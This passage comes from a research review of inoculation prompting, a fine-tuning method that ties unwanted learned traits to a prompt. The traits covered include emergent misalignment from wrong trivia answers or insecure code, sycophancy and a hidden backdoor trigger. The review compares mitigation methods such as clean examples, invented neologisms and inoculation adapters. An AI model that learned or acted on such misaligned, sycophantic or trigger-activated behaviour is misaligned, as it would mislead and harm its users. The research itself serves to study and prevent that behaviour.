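| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia answers | 21.6% | 11.6% |
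| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia answers | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia answers | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a class | 8.0% | 0% |

Including written-out reasoning in the training answers also helped. Dubiński and colleagues found that DeepSeek's rate was 3.1% after training on answers with reasoning and 6.3% after training on the same answers without it. These results may partly explain why Anthropic had more success, since its models learned from their own attempts and reasoned before answering.

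Another remedy is to make the trigger hard to use. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) ties the unwanted behaviour to an invented label that users cannot type. But an invented label isn't enough by itself. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used one in an earlier stage of training, and ordinary English synonyms for the label often still triggered the behaviour.

### Wanted learning can be confined too

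A fixed training prompt may tie everything the model learns to that prompt, including the skills the developer wants. Riché and Warncke call this conditionalization. They repeated seven experiments from the two original papers and added prompts with irrelevant facts, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." In six of the seven experiments, inoculation prompts reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait. In five of the seven, the irrelevant prompts also noticeably suppressed some traits.

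This conflicts with the weak results for irrelevant prompts in the original papers. Riché and Warncke used weaker models and trained only once per condition, so some of their results may be due to chance. They conclude that inoculation has a real effect of its own when it works well, but that conditionalization can make it look more effective than it is.

Replacing the fixed prompt with thousands of paraphrases often restored the wanted trait, but usually brought back some of the unwanted one. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) found that inoculation suppressed accompanying traits more strongly when the loss was calculated on the prompt as well as the answer.

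*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses two problems with inoculation prompts: wanted learning can stay confined to the prompt, and unwanted behaviour can return. The method needs a few clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. In the main tests, these were 5% of the data, repeated until they made up 25% of training. The clean examples appear under varied ordinary prompts, and all the others appear under the inoculation prompt. This trains the model to continue the wanted behaviour when nobody requests the unwanted one.

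In all six of their experiments, this reduced unwanted behaviour under unrelated prompts more than standard inoculation did. On average it also preserved more of the wanted trait, even when standard inoculation repeated the same clean examples just as often. But mistaking bad examples for clean ones substantially weakened the protection, and users could still get the unwanted behaviour by asking for it.

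### Knowing what to ask for

The developer must know about an unwanted trait before writing a prompt for it, and small differences in wording can change how well the prompt works. Wichers and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on conversations in which the user was always right, which taught it to agree with wrong answers too. Training with the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this habit, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that models trained with such prompts on a similar task rarely corrected the user's mistake, even when they agreed less.

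General prompts reduce the need to predict exactly which unwanted behaviour a model will learn. Tan and colleagues' "malicious, evil" prompt worked on three datasets. They also protected a model against a hidden trigger in its training data with a prompt that mentioned "an unusual token" without identifying it. Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general prompts worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, whereas supervised fine-tuning needed quite specific ones for the best results. This may be because in reinforcement learning the model writes its answers under the same prompt, so the prompt already accounts for the model's behaviour.

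Sometimes no prompt can elicit the unwanted trait, for example because the model refuses to produce hate speech. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the prompt with a small set of added weights trained on that trait. They keep these weights attached and frozen during fine-tuning, then discard them. This worked in all three tests with hard-to-elicit traits, where inoculation prompts did poorly. Compared with prompting, the simplest version also created fewer and weaker accidental triggers, but across nine experiments it preserved less of the wanted trait.

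### Is this the same as choosing a low-loss prompt?

Inoculation and Shi and colleagues' low-loss prompts both reduce what training has to change, but inoculation needs to lower only the loss that comes from the unwanted behaviour. Suppose a model's loss on a capitalized Spanish answer is 5, of which 3 comes from the Spanish and 2 from the capitals, and the developer wants only the capitals. A prompt that asks for Spanish might lower the loss from the Spanish to 0.5 and leave the loss from the capitals at 2. A prompt that asks for capitalized Spanish might lower them to 0.5 and 0.2. The second prompt gives a lower total loss, but training would then do little to teach the model to capitalize. Riché and Warncke warn that prompts that ask for everything the data teach can prevent the model from learning any of it.

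The methods also differ after training. Shi and colleagues keep using the chosen prompt, so the new skill can depend on it. Inoculation removes the prompt, so the wanted skill has to work without it.

Riché and colleagues found that attaching their added weights lowered the initial loss, as the proposed mechanism predicts. Dubiński and colleagues varied the loss more systematically. They collected wrong trivia answers from five models, ranked them by the probability the model to be trained assigned to them, and used the ranking to make five training sets. With inoculation, DeepSeek's misalignment rate under the training prompt rose from 0.2% after training on the most likely answers to 8.7% on the fourth set, then fell to 7.4% on the least likely. Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 2.7% on the first set to 15.8% on the fourth.

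Without inoculation, DeepSeek's rate was between 17.9% and 24.9% on every set and tended to fall slightly as the answers became less likely. Training on likely text therefore did not limit misalignment by itself, but it made inoculation more effective. This experiment varied the answers rather than the prompts and did not measure forgetting. None of these studies tests whether the prompts that best preserve a model's existing abilities also best limit the spread of an unwanted trait.
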